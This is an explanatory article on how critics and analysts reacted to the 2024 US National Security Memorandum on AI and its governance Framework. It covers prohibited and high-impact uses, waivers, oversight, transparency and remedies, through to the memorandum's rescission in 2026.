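# Reactions to the 2024 US National Security Memorandum on AI

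## What the memorandum and its Framework required

On 24 October 2024 President Joe Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), the first United States policy on artificial intelligence (AI) to span both defence and intelligence. The detailed rules were in the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which the White House published the same day. It prohibited agencies from using AI for certain purposes, required safeguards for risky uses, and set a procedure for waiving those safeguards. Biden instructed the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster while protecting civil rights, privacy and safety. Critics doubted that the instruction to protect these would bind agencies that work largely in secret and could waive some of the rules themselves. Writing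 in Just Security, an online forum on national security law, someone who co-wrote the White House's earlier *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* asked whether the memorandum placed any meaningful restrictions on these agencies and answered "kind of, maybe." On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

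### The gap in the earlier rules

Most of the federal government already had rules on AI. In March 2024 Shalanda Young, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies operate, issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, known as M-24-10. It required every agency to appoint a Chief AI Officer. It also set minimum practices for AI that affected people's rights or safety, including an impact assessment, testing in real-world conditions, review by an office that had not built the system, and continued monitoring. An agency that had not adopted these practices by 1 December 2024 had to stop using the AI unless OMB gave it more time or its Chief AI Officer granted a waiver. The officer had to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency had to publish a summary with the justification,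 as far as law and government-wide policy allowed.

None of this applied to AI used as a component of a "national security system". The National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *national security system* reproduces the statutory definition. It covers an information system, run by an agency or its contractor, that involves intelligence activities, cryptologic work, the command of military forces or equipment that is part of a weapon, or that is critical to a military or intelligence mission. Routine payroll, finance, logistics and personnel systems do not count as mission-critical. A system also qualifies if procedures for classified information protect it at all times.

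The exemption thus applied to particular systems rather than whole agencies. The Department of Homeland Security, for instance, could run some of its AI under M-24-10 and some outside it, and the public would have trouble telling which was which. The Just Security contributor noted that the line between national security and domestic uses has always been blurred, for example at the border. Intelligence agencies were also exempt from M-24-10's minimum practices, whatever kind of system they used.

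Young's stated reason for leaving national security systems out was that other policies governed them. A footnote listed the Defense Department's responsible AI strategy, the intelligence community's ethics principles, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and a memorandum still in preparation. Biden had ordered that memorandum in section 4.8 of Executive Order 14110, his general AI order of 30 October 2023. The text in the Federal Register (2023) gave the national security adviser and the deputy chief of staff for policy 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to send the President a draft. The draft had to guide agencies on the "continued adoption" of AI, including through specific risk-management practices wherever AI might affect the rights or safety of people in the United States and, "in appropriate contexts", of people elsewhere. It also had to address adversaries' use of AI. The order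 thus already called for the pairing of faster adoption with safeguards that later drew so much comment.

### Three objectives and a classified annex

Biden's memorandum set three objectives for the United States: to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI; to use powerful AI, with appropriate safeguards, for national security; and to build an international framework for governing AI.

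The first objective included measures to attract foreign specialists, speed up the construction of data centres and power supply, and protect American developers from espionage. It also made the AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department the main government contact for voluntary testing of frontier models (general-purpose systems near the cutting edge of performance). The second objective covered hiring, procurement and the sharing of AI systems between agencies, along with the risk rules detailed in the Framework. Under the third, the State Department had 120 days to write a strategy for promoting international norms, including for military use. A classified annex, which outside readers could not assess, covered further matters, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI.

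The two documents also differed in the technology they covered. The memorandum dealt almost entirely with frontier models and mostly ignored the systems that agencies had built in the previous decade, according to *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, an analysis by Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The Framework covered any AI that was part of a national security system. Face recognition and watchlist scoring, which worried civil-liberties groups more than chatbots did, therefore fell mainly under the Framework.

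### How the Framework sorted uses of AI

The Framework had four "pillars": restrictions on use, minimum practices, cataloguing and monitoring, and training and accountability. An agency first had to review each existing or planned use of AI and decide which rules applied.

The Framework prohibited using AI for nine purposes, including tracking people solely because they exercised constitutional rights and removing human control over decisions on nuclear weapons. It classed a use as "high-impact" if AI output served as "a principal basis" for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, rights, safety or democratic values. It presumed that certain activities were high-impact if AI controlled or significantly influenced their outcome, such as identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military or police action, classifying someone as a suspected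 terrorist, and determining a person's immigration status. The presumption also covered the activities that M-24-10 listed as affecting rights or safety, if they took place in the United States, affected US persons or bore on immigration. A separate category covered AI that influenced hiring, promotion, dismissal or medical findings for government personnel. Autonomous weapons remained under the Pentagon's own directive.

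Agencies had to follow the minimum practices for high-impact uses. An agency had to write down the AI's purpose, its expected benefit and how it might fail, and show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency was not to use the system. It then had to test the AI in a realistic setting and, "to the extent practicable", obtain an evaluation from a reviewer who had not helped to develop it. Other practices covered discrimination, operators' tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, training, human oversight and regular monitoring. The Framework encouraged but did not require the same steps for uses below the high-impact threshold.

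A Chief AI Officer could waive one or more of these practices for a specific application for up to a year, and could renew the waiver. Each year, agencies also had to send the national security adviser an inventory of their high-impact uses, including those under waiver.

The Chief AI Officer was responsible for both promoting AI within the agency and managing its risks. M-24-10 combined the same two jobs, but it made the deputy secretary chair of the larger agencies' AI governance boards and the Chief AI Officer vice-chair. Under the Framework, the Chief AI Officer or a designee chaired the board. The board still had to include senior officials for privacy and civil liberties, law and cybersecurity, among others. Even so, the officer who granted waivers also chaired the board that was supposed to check whether the AI performed as intended, or chose its chair.

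### Why the rules sat in a separate document

The Deputies Committee of the National Security Council, a group of senior officials just below cabinet rank, could change the Framework at a meeting, while changing the memorandum would have taken another act of the President. CSIS gave this difference as one of the reasons for having two documents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) presented it as an advantage, since regular updates would let the rules keep pace with technical advances.

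In the memorandum, Biden set minimum requirements for the Framework and any successor to it: a Chief AI Officer and a governance board in each agency, a category of prohibited uses, a category of high-impact uses with its definition, a list of the types of safeguard, an annual inventory and a waiver process. The nine prohibited uses themselves appeared only in the Framework, so the deputies could have added, rewritten or removed prohibitions without a new presidential memorandum, although they could not have abolished the category.

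Each department that used AI in national security systems also had to issue its own guidance, publicly where feasible, and could add prohibited or high-impact categories suited to its missions. Biden wanted the Framework to match M-24-10 "to the extent feasible, appropriate, and consistent with applicable law".

### Deadlines on either side of an inauguration

The prohibitions carried no grace period. Nearly everything else did, and the deadlines straddled the change of administration on 20 January 2025.

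| Date | Days after issue | What was due |
|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2024 | 45 | A coordination group of Chief AI Officers from the main national security agencies |
| 23 December 2024 | 60 | A Chief AI Officer and an AI governance board in every covered agency |
| 22 April 2025 | 180 | The minimum practices for high-impact uses; each department's own guidance |
| 21 July 2025 | 270 | Updated data-management policies; the first progress reports to the President |

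Before the November election, Allen and Goldston pointed out that a new president would be in office when many of the deadlines arrived, whoever won. During the 88 days Biden remained in office after signing the memorandum, agencies did not yet have to follow the minimum practices, but only to have the officials who would apply them in place.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The revocation did not in itself cancel what agencies had done under the order, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, but another order three days later began a review of those actions. On 3 April 2025 Young's successor at OMB, Russell Vought, replaced M-24-10 with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*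 (2025), or M-25-21, which kept the exemption for national security systems. In a footnote, Vought referred agencies to the same Pentagon and intelligence policies that Young had cited. He did not mention NSM-25 or the Framework, although both remained formally in force.

The replacement also made it unclear whether agencies were still meant to use the list in an appendix to M-24-10. The Framework had incorporated that appendix into its own list of high-impact activities, but Vought withdrew M-24-10 nineteen days before the minimum practices took effect. Elsewhere the Framework referred to M-24-10 "and its successor policies", but the passage on the appendix lacked those words.

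### What the critics had asked for

Civil-liberties groups set out their demands before the memorandum was issued. On 23 July 2024, three days before the draft was due to reach the President, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024) announced a joint letter to the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and the White House deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed. Twelve organisations signed it, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the Center for Democracy & Technology, Access Now, the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, and the Brennan Center, which posted the letter in full. Three individuals from the Council on Foreign Relations and the Atlantic Council also signed in a personal capacity.

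The signatories praised M-24-10 and wanted it to be the baseline for national security systems, with the same standards for assessment, testing, oversight and procurement, and particular attention to bias. This was partly because they thought agencies could choose the looser rules if there were two sets. Some systems, such as those that monitor ports of entry, serve both ordinary enforcement and national security, and agencies across the government license the same commercial products.

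They asked for "clear and narrow parameters" on waivers, so that an agency could waive a safeguard only where strictly necessary and for a limited time. They wanted the government to disclose which systems the memorandum covered, how agencies used AI in them and what safeguards applied, with unclassified summaries where the details had to stay secret. They also asked for regular reports to Congress and to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes.

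The signatories pressed hardest for oversight from outside the agencies. They wrote that the national security state should not be allowed to "grade its own homework on ...". Internal privacy and civil-liberties offices had often failed to protect constitutional norms against operational pressure, so the signatories wanted those offices strengthened. They also urged the administration to work with Congress on expanding the Oversight Board's jurisdiction and resources or creating an equivalent, which a presidential memorandum could not have done alone.

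Finally, the letter listed uses so dangerous that they "must be banned outright or heavily restricted": mass surveillance, target selection for military strikes, emotion recognition, profiling and risk scoring, tools that track protected speech and other activities, predictive policing, social media monitoring and immigration enforcement. The signatories thus did not insist on a complete ban for every use, and strict conditions on AI in immigration enforcement, for example, could have satisfied them. They did not specify which uses should be banned and which restricted, or how strict the restrictions should be.

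## Whether the prohibitions and waivers left loopholes

The Framework's nine prohibitions included some of the uses that worried the July 2024 signatories, such as emotion recognition and tracking people for their political activity. But the prohibitions had qualifiers, and an agency could go ahead with a use that fell just outside the wording.

| An agency could not use AI to | Qualifier | What remained possible |
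|---|---|---|
| Profile, target or track people for exercising their rights | "based solely on" that exercise | Tracking them for that and some other reason |
| Suppress or burden free speech or the right to a lawyer | "unlawfully" | Any burden the law already permitted |
| Disadvantage people by ethnicity, sex, religion or similar traits | "unlawfully" | Any difference in treatment the law already permitted |
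| Detect or infer a person's emotional state | "except for a lawful and justified reason" | Any use with such a reason; the health of consenting staff was only an example |
| Infer religion, race, sexual orientation, political identity or similar traits | "relying solely on biometrics data" | Inferring them from biometrics combined with other data |
| Estimate civilian casualties and collateral damage before a strike | "without" rigorous testing and trained human oversight | Estimates from a tested system, with trained staff responsible |
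| Decide a person's immigration status, including asylum | "final determination" | Recommendations and risk scores for an official who decides |
| Issue intelligence reports based solely on AI output | "without sufficient warnings" | The same reports with a warning |
| Remove the human "in the loop" from presidential decisions on using nuclear weapons | Only for actions "critical to" those decisions | AI support for those actions, with a human involved |

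All nine prohibitions applied only where an agency used AI "with the intent or purpose" of doing the forbidden thing. A screening tool that flagged one ethnic group more often than others would not have breached the ban on discrimination if nobody intended it to. The minimum practices required agencies to address that kind of bias. The two bans containing the word "unlawfully" added little, since the law already forbade the same conduct with or without AI.

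Uses that fell outside a prohibition were usually still subject to other rules. The high-impact list included AI that influenced an asylum decision without making it, and AI that was the sole means of producing finished intelligence. The Framework was stricter on emotion recognition than M-24-10, the rules for ordinary agencies, in which Young had required safeguards for AI that detects emotions but had not banned it.

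### The argument over "solely"

In separate contributions to Just Security, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center and Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) both argued that agencies could usually avoid the ban on tracking people for exercising their rights. The ban applied only if the exercise of rights was the sole basis for targeting someone, and agencies can typically cite another reason as well. Toomey added that even a "vague or unfounded" reason would be enough.

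They were plainly right about the wording. Whether an agency can usually find another reason depends partly on what counts as one. An agency that used AI to track a student solely because she organised protests against American arms sales would have broken the rule. But if she also exchanged messages with a campaigner abroad, an analyst could record them as a possible sign of foreign influence. One could object that the messages are also free expression and association, both of which the Framework named as protected, so the agency would still be acting solely on protected activity. The agency could answer that it was interested in the campaigner's possible government ties. The Framework did not specify how strong the second reason had to be or require anyone to write it down. The agency would probably have settled the question in its own favour.

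Patel and Toomey relied on the record of the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which have long had similar rules. In guidance on online investigations, the FBI (2022) tells employees that the bureau can never base its conduct "solely" on a person's legal exercise of First Amendment rights, such as speech, religion and assembly. An FBI spokesperson cited the same rule to The Intercept (2019) after a report accused the bureau of persistently monitoring peace, racial justice and environmental groups.

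The most detailed evidence on the FBI comes from the Justice Department's inspector general, who in 2010 reviewed investigations from 2001 to 2006 involving Greenpeace, the animal-rights group PETA and several pacifist organisations. The review did not find that the FBI had targeted any group because of its First Amendment activities, but it found that the grounds for some investigations were weak. In one case the FBI investigated Greenpeace members for three years while giving "little or no basis" for suspecting a federal crime. A rule against acting "solely" on protected activity therefore did not prevent long investigations of activists on thin evidence.

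One episode in the review closely fits Toomey's description. On a slow day after Thanksgiving in 2002, a supervisor sent a probationary agent to an anti-war event in Pittsburgh to look for terrorism suspects. The FBI later told Congress and the public that the surveillance had concerned a particular person of interest. The inspector general found no evidence of this and thought staff had more likely been trying to justify the surveillance than been careless. Even so, the surveillance had not violated the guidelines in force at the time.

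DHS's Office of Intelligence and Analysis may not collect intelligence for the "sole purpose" of monitoring protected activity. Reynolds and Patel (2023), in *A New Vision for Domestic Intelligence*, call this "an empty protection" because officers can always point to one of the office's broad missions, such as countering terrorism. In the summer of 2020, for example, the office issued guidance that let officers collect information about lawful demonstrations if it helped them assess threats to monuments. The office also compiled dossiers on people cited or arrested at protests in Portland, Oregon, and circulated three reports on tweets by two journalists. One of the journalists, the editor of the legal website Lawfare, wrote that the office had done exactly what intelligence agencies are not supposed to do. Patel (2021), in *Written Testimony of Faiza Patel*, gave a Senate committee earlier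 examples, including a 2008 report about a conference flier at an Ohio mosque.

The office seems to have evaded the ban in some of these cases and simply broken it in others. The monuments guidance supplied a second purpose, so a ban without the word "solely" might have stopped it. The office probably broke the rule as written when it reported on the journalists' tweets, since it is hard to see any second purpose for doing so. Tighter wording would not have helped in that case unless someone enforced it.

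The word "solely" also has a legitimate function. The FBI opened its PETA cases to find out whether the group or its leaders were funding or directing crimes by the Animal Liberation Front. A ban on any targeting that took account of advocacy could have blocked that inquiry. But the drafters could have kept the word and still required a documented second reason, which the Framework's prohibition did not do. The FBI had agreed to a similar recommendation, made by the inspector general in 2010, that it name the federal crime it suspected whenever it opened an investigation connected with protected activity.

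More recent reporting suggests that low thresholds are still a problem. According to Reason's *The FBI Bent Its Own Rules To Spy on 1,100 'Sensitive' Targets* (2026), the bureau used "assessments", which require less evidence than investigations, to look into religious figures, journalists and activists, among others. The record supports Patel and Toomey's claim that agencies can find a second reason when they want one. But it cannot show how rarely the rule stops surveillance, because there is little public evidence of surveillance that officials decided against.

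### What counted as high-impact

Patel found the rules on high-impact uses "more interesting" than the prohibitions. Those rules could well have covered the student in the example above. The Framework presumed that AI was high-impact if it significantly influenced whether an agency classified someone as a national security threat, or if law enforcement used it to monitor social media in the United States.

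An agency had to decide whether AI output was "a principal basis" for a risky decision when the activity was not on the list. M-24-10 contained the same test. Amos Toh, a senior counsel at the Brennan Center, told Federal News Network in 2024 that this test and the waivers were the two main ways for agencies to exempt themselves from M-24-10's safeguards. The agency and its Chief AI Officer decided whether the test was met, and Toh thought the criteria were "highly subjective". An agency could argue, for instance, that an AI score was not a principal basis for a decision because its analysts had also weighed other evidence.

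The listed activities had a lower threshold, since AI needed only to control or "significantly influence" the outcome. Under M-24-10, a Chief AI Officer had to document a risk assessment to overturn such a presumption and report the decision to OMB within 30 days. The Framework set no procedure for overturning its presumptions, so an agency could apparently have decided that a listed use was not high-impact and kept fewer records of the decision than a civilian agency would have.

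The presumptions were also narrower abroad, where M-24-10's list applied only to activities that affected US persons or concerned immigration. That list included face recognition, location tracking and "applying kinetic force", meaning physical attack. An agency that used AI for these purposes against foreigners overseas had to apply the general definition instead. Many such uses would have met that definition, because it covered risks to human rights and safety anywhere. Two presumptions had no geographical limit: real-time biometric tracking for military or police action, and classifying people as suspected terrorists.

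In 2023 the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, to restrict such weapons without prohibiting them, according to Breaking Defense's *How new White House AI memo impacts, and restricts, the Pentagon*. Because the Framework deferred to that directive, campaigners who wanted new limits on AI-controlled drones gained almost nothing. The Framework did cover AI that analyses information for people deciding whether to use lethal force. In NSPM-11, the White House ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that.

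### When an agency could waive the safeguards

Liang (2024) pointed out in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* that a waiver could lift minimum practices but not prohibitions. No Chief AI Officer could authorise an agency to track people solely for their speech. Because agencies could not waive the prohibitions, qualifiers such as "solely" mattered more.

The officer could waive a practice only after finding that following it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", cause "exceptionally grave damage to national security", or increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety. The finding had to be in writing and based on an assessment of the particular system and its context. The officer also had to track all waivers centrally and reassess a waiver if circumstances changed significantly.

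| | M-24-10 | The Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Greater risk to safety or rights "overall"; unacceptable impediment to critical operations | Greater risk to privacy, civil liberties or safety; unacceptable impediment to critical operations; exceptionally grave damage to national security |
| Who decided | Chief AI Officer, who could not delegate | Chief AI Officer, who could not delegate |
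| Whom the officer involved | Other relevant officials | Civil liberties and privacy officers "or other relevant agency officials" |
| Term | No fixed term, but yearly certification | Up to one year, renewable |
| Report | To OMB within 30 days | To agency leadership immediately; to the department head and the national security adviser within three days |

Before the memorandum appeared, the Brennan Center had warned of a "two-tiered approach" with only weak protections for national security uses. The Framework's waiver rules were in some respects stricter than those for other government uses, since waivers expired and officers had to report them sooner. The third ground for a waiver, exceptionally grave damage to national security, was probably less important than it looks, because an agency that could prove such damage could usually also show an unacceptable impediment to its operations,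 which was easier.

Dropping the word "overall" may have mattered more. For example, testing a system for bias can require data on people's ethnicity or religion, and collecting that data carries a privacy risk. Under the Framework's wording, an officer could arguably have waived the test because of that risk, even if the test would have prevented greater harm.

The main weakness was that neither policy defined an "unacceptable impediment", the ground for waivers that they shared. The Framework also did not limit renewals. These gaps left waivers looser than the Brennan Center (2024) and its fellow signatories had wanted. Toh, discussing M-24-10, argued that agencies should never be able to waive the impact assessment, and that an agency in a hurry could do a short one first and a fuller one later. The Framework let officers waive it, but every waiver needed its own risk assessment, so an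 agency would still have had to do something close to Toh's short version.

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, and Brianna Rosen, a senior fellow at Just Security, seem to have criticised the waivers without using the details in the Framework. Both former White House officials wrote about it as if it were still to come, although it had appeared on the same day as the memorandum. In the memorandum, the White House told agencies only to balance safeguards against the need to use AI for "critical agency missions and operations". Rosen concluded that the executive branch "is not tying its hands".

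Deeks urged the Framework's drafters to set a high bar for waivers and to consider having the National Security Council lead a multi-agency review of high-impact operations. The written findings, the time limit and the ban on delegation partly met the first recommendation, but the Framework contained nothing like the joint review. The national security adviser learned of a waiver only after the officer had granted it, and had no stated power to overturn it.

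CSIS was more favourable, describing the ban on delegation, the annual review and the rapid reporting as measures against excessive or unjustified use of waivers. It still considered the waiver power a significant increase in every Chief AI Officer's authority.

### A watchlist tool under the rules

Suppose an intelligence agency wanted an AI tool to search travel, financial and social media records and flag people for a terrorist watchlist. The Framework would apply rather than M-24-10, because the tool would serve intelligence activities.

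The prohibitions would have barred an agency from building a tool to flag people solely for their religious or political posts, or to infer their religion from their faces alone. But if the tool combined the posts with travel history, the ban on tracking people "solely" for exercising their rights would probably not have applied.

The tool would then almost certainly have counted as high-impact, because the Framework's list included classifying people as known or suspected terrorists to inform decisions that could affect their liberty, employment or ability to enter the country. The agency might have replied that its analysts, not the tool, chose whom to put forward. But if the analysts looked only at people the tool had flagged, the agency could hardly have denied that the tool significantly influenced the result.

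From 22 April 2025, the agency would have had to follow the minimum practices before using the tool. Its risk assessment would have had to cover the quality of the records and failures such as confusing two people with the same name. The Chief AI Officer could have served as the independent reviewer. The agency would also have had to check, where applicable, whether the tool made more errors for some demographic groups than for others, and make clear who was accountable for each decision. The practices did not require the agency to notify the people it flagged or hear their appeals. M-24-10 required notice and a chance to appeal where lawful and practical, but the Framework kept these protections only for government personnel.

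Suppose the agency feared an imminent attack and comparing error rates between groups would take two months. The Chief AI Officer could have waived the comparison by finding in writing that the delay would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer would have had to consult the civil liberties and privacy officers or other relevant officials, tell the agency's leadership at once, and inform the department head and the national security adviser within three days. The tool could then have run without the comparison for up to a year, or longer if the officer renewed the waiver. The other practices would still have applied unless the officer waived them too, and the Framework did not limit how many an officer could waive for one tool.

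The Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had classified some cases of nonviolent civil disobedience as terrorism, which put the people under investigation on a watchlist. An AI tool trained on such records could repeat the error on a larger scale.

### The case for the lists, and the fear that they went too far

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, gave the memorandum a verdict of "kind of, maybe" but thought the Framework "more promising". He noticed the caveats, but was encouraged that the government had listed uses serious enough to avoid, including emotion detection. He also thought the two documents protected people more than the law required. Michael Horowitz, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post working on AI, told Breaking Defense that the policy balanced rapid adoption with clarity about what was not allowed.

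Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worried instead that the lists of prohibited and high-impact uses would "unduly" limit national security work. Pugh argued in Just Security that the technology was changing quickly and that China would not respect American limits. Pugh and R Street's *Implications of Biden's national security memorandum for artificial intelligence* both called for officials to review the lists at the outset and continually afterwards. The Deputies Committee had the power to do so.

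Neither piece named a useful application that the Framework would have blocked, and both cited the section of the memorandum that called for the lists rather than the lists themselves. The prohibitions give Pugh's objection little support. Agencies could still use AI to estimate casualties, write intelligence reports and screen immigrants, on certain conditions. If Patel and Toomey were right that the bans were narrow, they can hardly have been much of an obstacle. Pugh's concern applies better to the minimum practices, since testing and documentation take time and staff even when a tool is sound. In NSPM-11, the Trump White House made a broader version of the complaint, blaming "undue bureaucracy" under previous administrations for slowing the adoption of AI, but it also named no prohibited use that agencies had needed.

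## Secrecy, outside oversight and legal force

Critics also doubted that anyone could make the agencies follow the rules. They often failed to distinguish between four complaints: the public could not see how the rules were applied, no outside body checked compliance, people harmed by AI had no remedy, and a later president could revoke the whole policy. These problems need different solutions. For example, publishing every waiver would not have given anyone a right of appeal, and an independent reviewer could have worked entirely in secret.

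### What the public could see

Deeks describes AI in national security agencies as a "double black box" because people cannot readily see how the algorithms reach their results, and the agencies use them inside secret operations. Outsiders cannot find out what a system did, and even insiders who know may be unable to explain why it did it. Publication can therefore solve only part of the problem. In Just Security, Deeks put more weight on making agencies justify their decisions to people "somewhat removed from the fray", such as members of Congress.

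Patel complained that outsiders did not know which programmes came under the memorandum and which under M-24-10, so they could hardly judge whether the safeguards were adequate. She expected the work the two documents required to happen "almost entirely behind closed doors".

The Framework did require agencies to publish some information:

| What was to be public | Who was responsible | Limits |
|---|---|---|
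| The number of waivers, and how many were active | The Secretary of Defense, the Director of National Intelligence and other department heads "as appropriate" | Yearly totals only |
| Prohibited and high-impact categories that a department had added | Department heads | Classified annexes allowed |
| A report on AI oversight, at least once a year | The privacy and civil liberties officer or another oversight official | Only as far as classification and the law allowed |

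The public would have learned little about any particular system from these disclosures. If the agency with the watchlist tool had waived the comparison of error rates between groups, the published total would have risen by one, but readers could not have known that the waiver concerned a watchlist or a test for bias. The public summaries of waivers under M-24-10 were more informative.

The most informative document was the yearly inventory of high-impact uses, in which agencies had to describe each use, its purpose, its risks and how they were managing those risks. They did not have to publish any of it. Some secrecy was unavoidable, since a description of a surveillance tool can help its targets evade it. But the July 2024 signatories had asked for unclassified summaries in such cases, which the Framework did not require for the inventory.

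### Who would check the agencies

The ACLU objected that the policy left national security agencies to police themselves. Rosen made the same point about waivers, which the intelligence agencies would both grant and oversee. She also regretted the lack of a mandatory external oversight board. Patel found external oversight "conspicuously absent" from both documents.

The Framework did not mention the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an obvious candidate for outside oversight. The board was already examining some national security uses of AI, and Patel and Toomey had proposed it as a template or even a forum for wider oversight.

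The drafters instead required every agency to have officials responsible for overseeing privacy, civil liberties, transparency and safety in its use of AI. These officials had to report directly to the agency's head or principal deputy, and department heads had to give them enough information, training and money. Agencies also had to update whistleblower protections, where appropriate, so that staff could report AI that harmed civil liberties or safety. Rosen welcomed the attention to whistleblowers but thought it "hardly a substitute for proper oversight".

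Internal oversight officials can see classified systems before an agency uses them and raise problems while there is still time to fix them. Patel objected that they had seldom managed to do so. DHS had an Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties and a Privacy Office, yet in her account they had consistently failed to stop religious profiling, surveillance of Americans for their political beliefs and intelligence reports on journalists. She blamed weak powers and a lack of support from the department's leaders. The Framework promised officials funding and access, which partly addressed the lack of support, but it did not change their statutory powers. Patel would have liked agencies to assign some of their new AI specialists to oversight work.

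### Whether Congress would hear anything

Deeks wrote that the memorandum contained no requirement to report any information to Congress, but she was discussing the memorandum alone. The Framework required civil liberties and privacy officers to include every waiver, with its scope, justification and supporting evidence, in their annual reporting under Public Law 110-53, a 2007 law that carried out recommendations of the 9/11 Commission. Section 803 of that law requires these officers to report to the head of their agency, the PCLOB and congressional committees, including the intelligence and judiciary committees.

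Congress and the PCLOB were therefore supposed to learn about waivers, although the Framework never named the PCLOB. Deeks's claim does not hold when the two documents are read together. Her concern is still partly valid, because the requirement covered only waivers and the work of the oversight officials, not the full inventory. An agency that used a risky system without a waiver did not have to describe it to Congress in these reports. Members would also have heard about a waiver only after it took effect, possibly many months later.

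Patel called the reporting rule "potentially important" but wanted to see how it worked. Earlier reports of this kind had often been "sanitized", perhaps because agency leaders vetted them. She also feared that agencies would read the exception for intelligence sources and methods too broadly. Congressional committees could have demanded more under their existing powers, but they would first have needed to know what to ask about.

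### What happened to the overseers

The bodies that were supposed to read or write these reports lost much of their capacity before the minimum practices took effect on 22 April 2025.

In January 2025 the Trump administration removed two Democratic members of the PCLOB, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten. Trump had nominated both in his first term, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. The chair was already due to leave, so only one member, a Republican, remained. LeBlanc told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that the board needs at least three members to conduct business. With only one, it could not open or close projects, though The Record reported that staff could continue work the board had already approved.

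LeBlanc and Felten sued, and a district judge ruled in May 2025 that they were still members. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended that ruling on 1 July while it considered the appeal. The two men had argued that their removal stopped the board from doing its statutory duties, but the judges replied that the Supreme Court had heard similar arguments about other agencies and still let the president's dismissals stand for the time being. Later that month the full D.C. Circuit declined to reconsider the suspension.

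The case was apparently still undecided in November 2026, when James (2026) sided with the dismissed members in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. If they win, probably only LeBlanc would return to the board, since the district judge had found that Felten could not serve past 29 January 2026.

DHS Secretary Kristi Noem shut the department's Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties on 21 March 2025 and fired most of its 150 staff. ProPublica reported that this froze about 600 investigations into civil rights abuses. The department also cut two offices that handled complaints about immigration services and detention. It said the three offices "often function as internal adversaries that slow down operations", according to CBS News' *DHS gutting offices that offer civil rights and immigration liaison services*.

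Advocacy groups sued to stop the closures. In May the department announced that all three offices would remain and perform their statutory functions. The groups attributed the announcement to an instruction from the judge, Government Executive (2025) reported, but the layoffs went ahead. The department told the court that it planned to staff the civil rights office with a head, 20 full-time employees and one more employee to write reports, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump fires nearly all DHS civil rights and civil liberties employees*. In July 2025 the judge denied the groups' request for an injunction as moot, and in March 2026 denied a motion to reconsider, according to Democracy Forward, which represents them. That month *Denouncing Into the Void* (Cuéllar Torres, Horan and Isacson, 2026) described the result as the dismantling of internal oversight at the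 department.

Patel had warned in 2024 that such offices were too weak even when fully staffed. The Framework contained no protection against an administration that saw them as an obstacle. It could require a department head to fund oversight officials adequately, but the department head decided what was adequate.

### Remedies for people harmed by AI

Toomey complained that the policy was silent on remedies for people harmed by AI systems, but it did address them for federal employees, military personnel and people with a government job offer. An agency had to tell them when AI had informed an adverse decision about their employment, such as a medical diagnosis or the denial of access to classified information. It also had to offer "timely human consideration" if they wanted to dispute the decision, where practicable and lawful. Agencies were to consult the workforce about such systems and,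 as appropriate, obtain consent from the people affected.

Toomey's claim was nearly right for everyone else. The Framework listed tasks that agencies "should" consider giving to their oversight officials, so an agency could consider a task, decide against it and still comply. One task was to make sure the agency had adequate procedures to "receive, investigate, respond to, and redress complaints" about its use of AI, including anonymous complaints where appropriate.

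Even a good complaint procedure would have helped few people unless they were told that AI had been used. A traveller whom an AI tool had flagged for a watchlist might notice repeated searches at the airport but could not know that software was involved. A government analyst who lost a security clearance partly because of a similar tool would be entitled to know that AI had played a part. One reason to treat the two differently is that telling a real terrorism suspect about the tool could ruin an investigation. But that reason does not apply to every high-impact use. An asylum seeker already knows that the government is making a decision, and an agency could often disclose that AI had influenced it without revealing anything secret.

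People also could not have gone to court to enforce the safeguards. A footnote stated that the Framework did not create "any right or benefit" enforceable against the government. Presidential directives commonly contain such a clause, and NSPM-11 has one too. People kept whatever rights they already had under the Constitution and statutes, so they could still have sued over unlawful discrimination, for instance, but not over an agency skipping a test or renewing a waiver without good reason.

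### Thirteen months in force

Patel ended her October 2024 comments by saying that nobody could be certain the documents would survive a new administration, which she called "the elephant in the room." Deeks had previously argued that Congress should pass a statute on high-risk national security AI. Her second choice was the multi-agency review, which a president could have abolished as easily as the memorandum.

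Trump left the memorandum in place for more than sixteen months after taking office. The minimum practices were formally in force for a little over thirteen months, long enough for a yearly report on waiver totals and for the earliest waivers to come up for renewal.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon or the Director of National Intelligence published any totals, or how many agencies completed their risk assessments. The inventories and individual waiver notices went to the national security adviser, so the public might not be able to tell whether an agency had complied fully or ignored the practices.

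In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The Framework still applied then, so any high-impact use of those systems should have gone through its assessments and tests.

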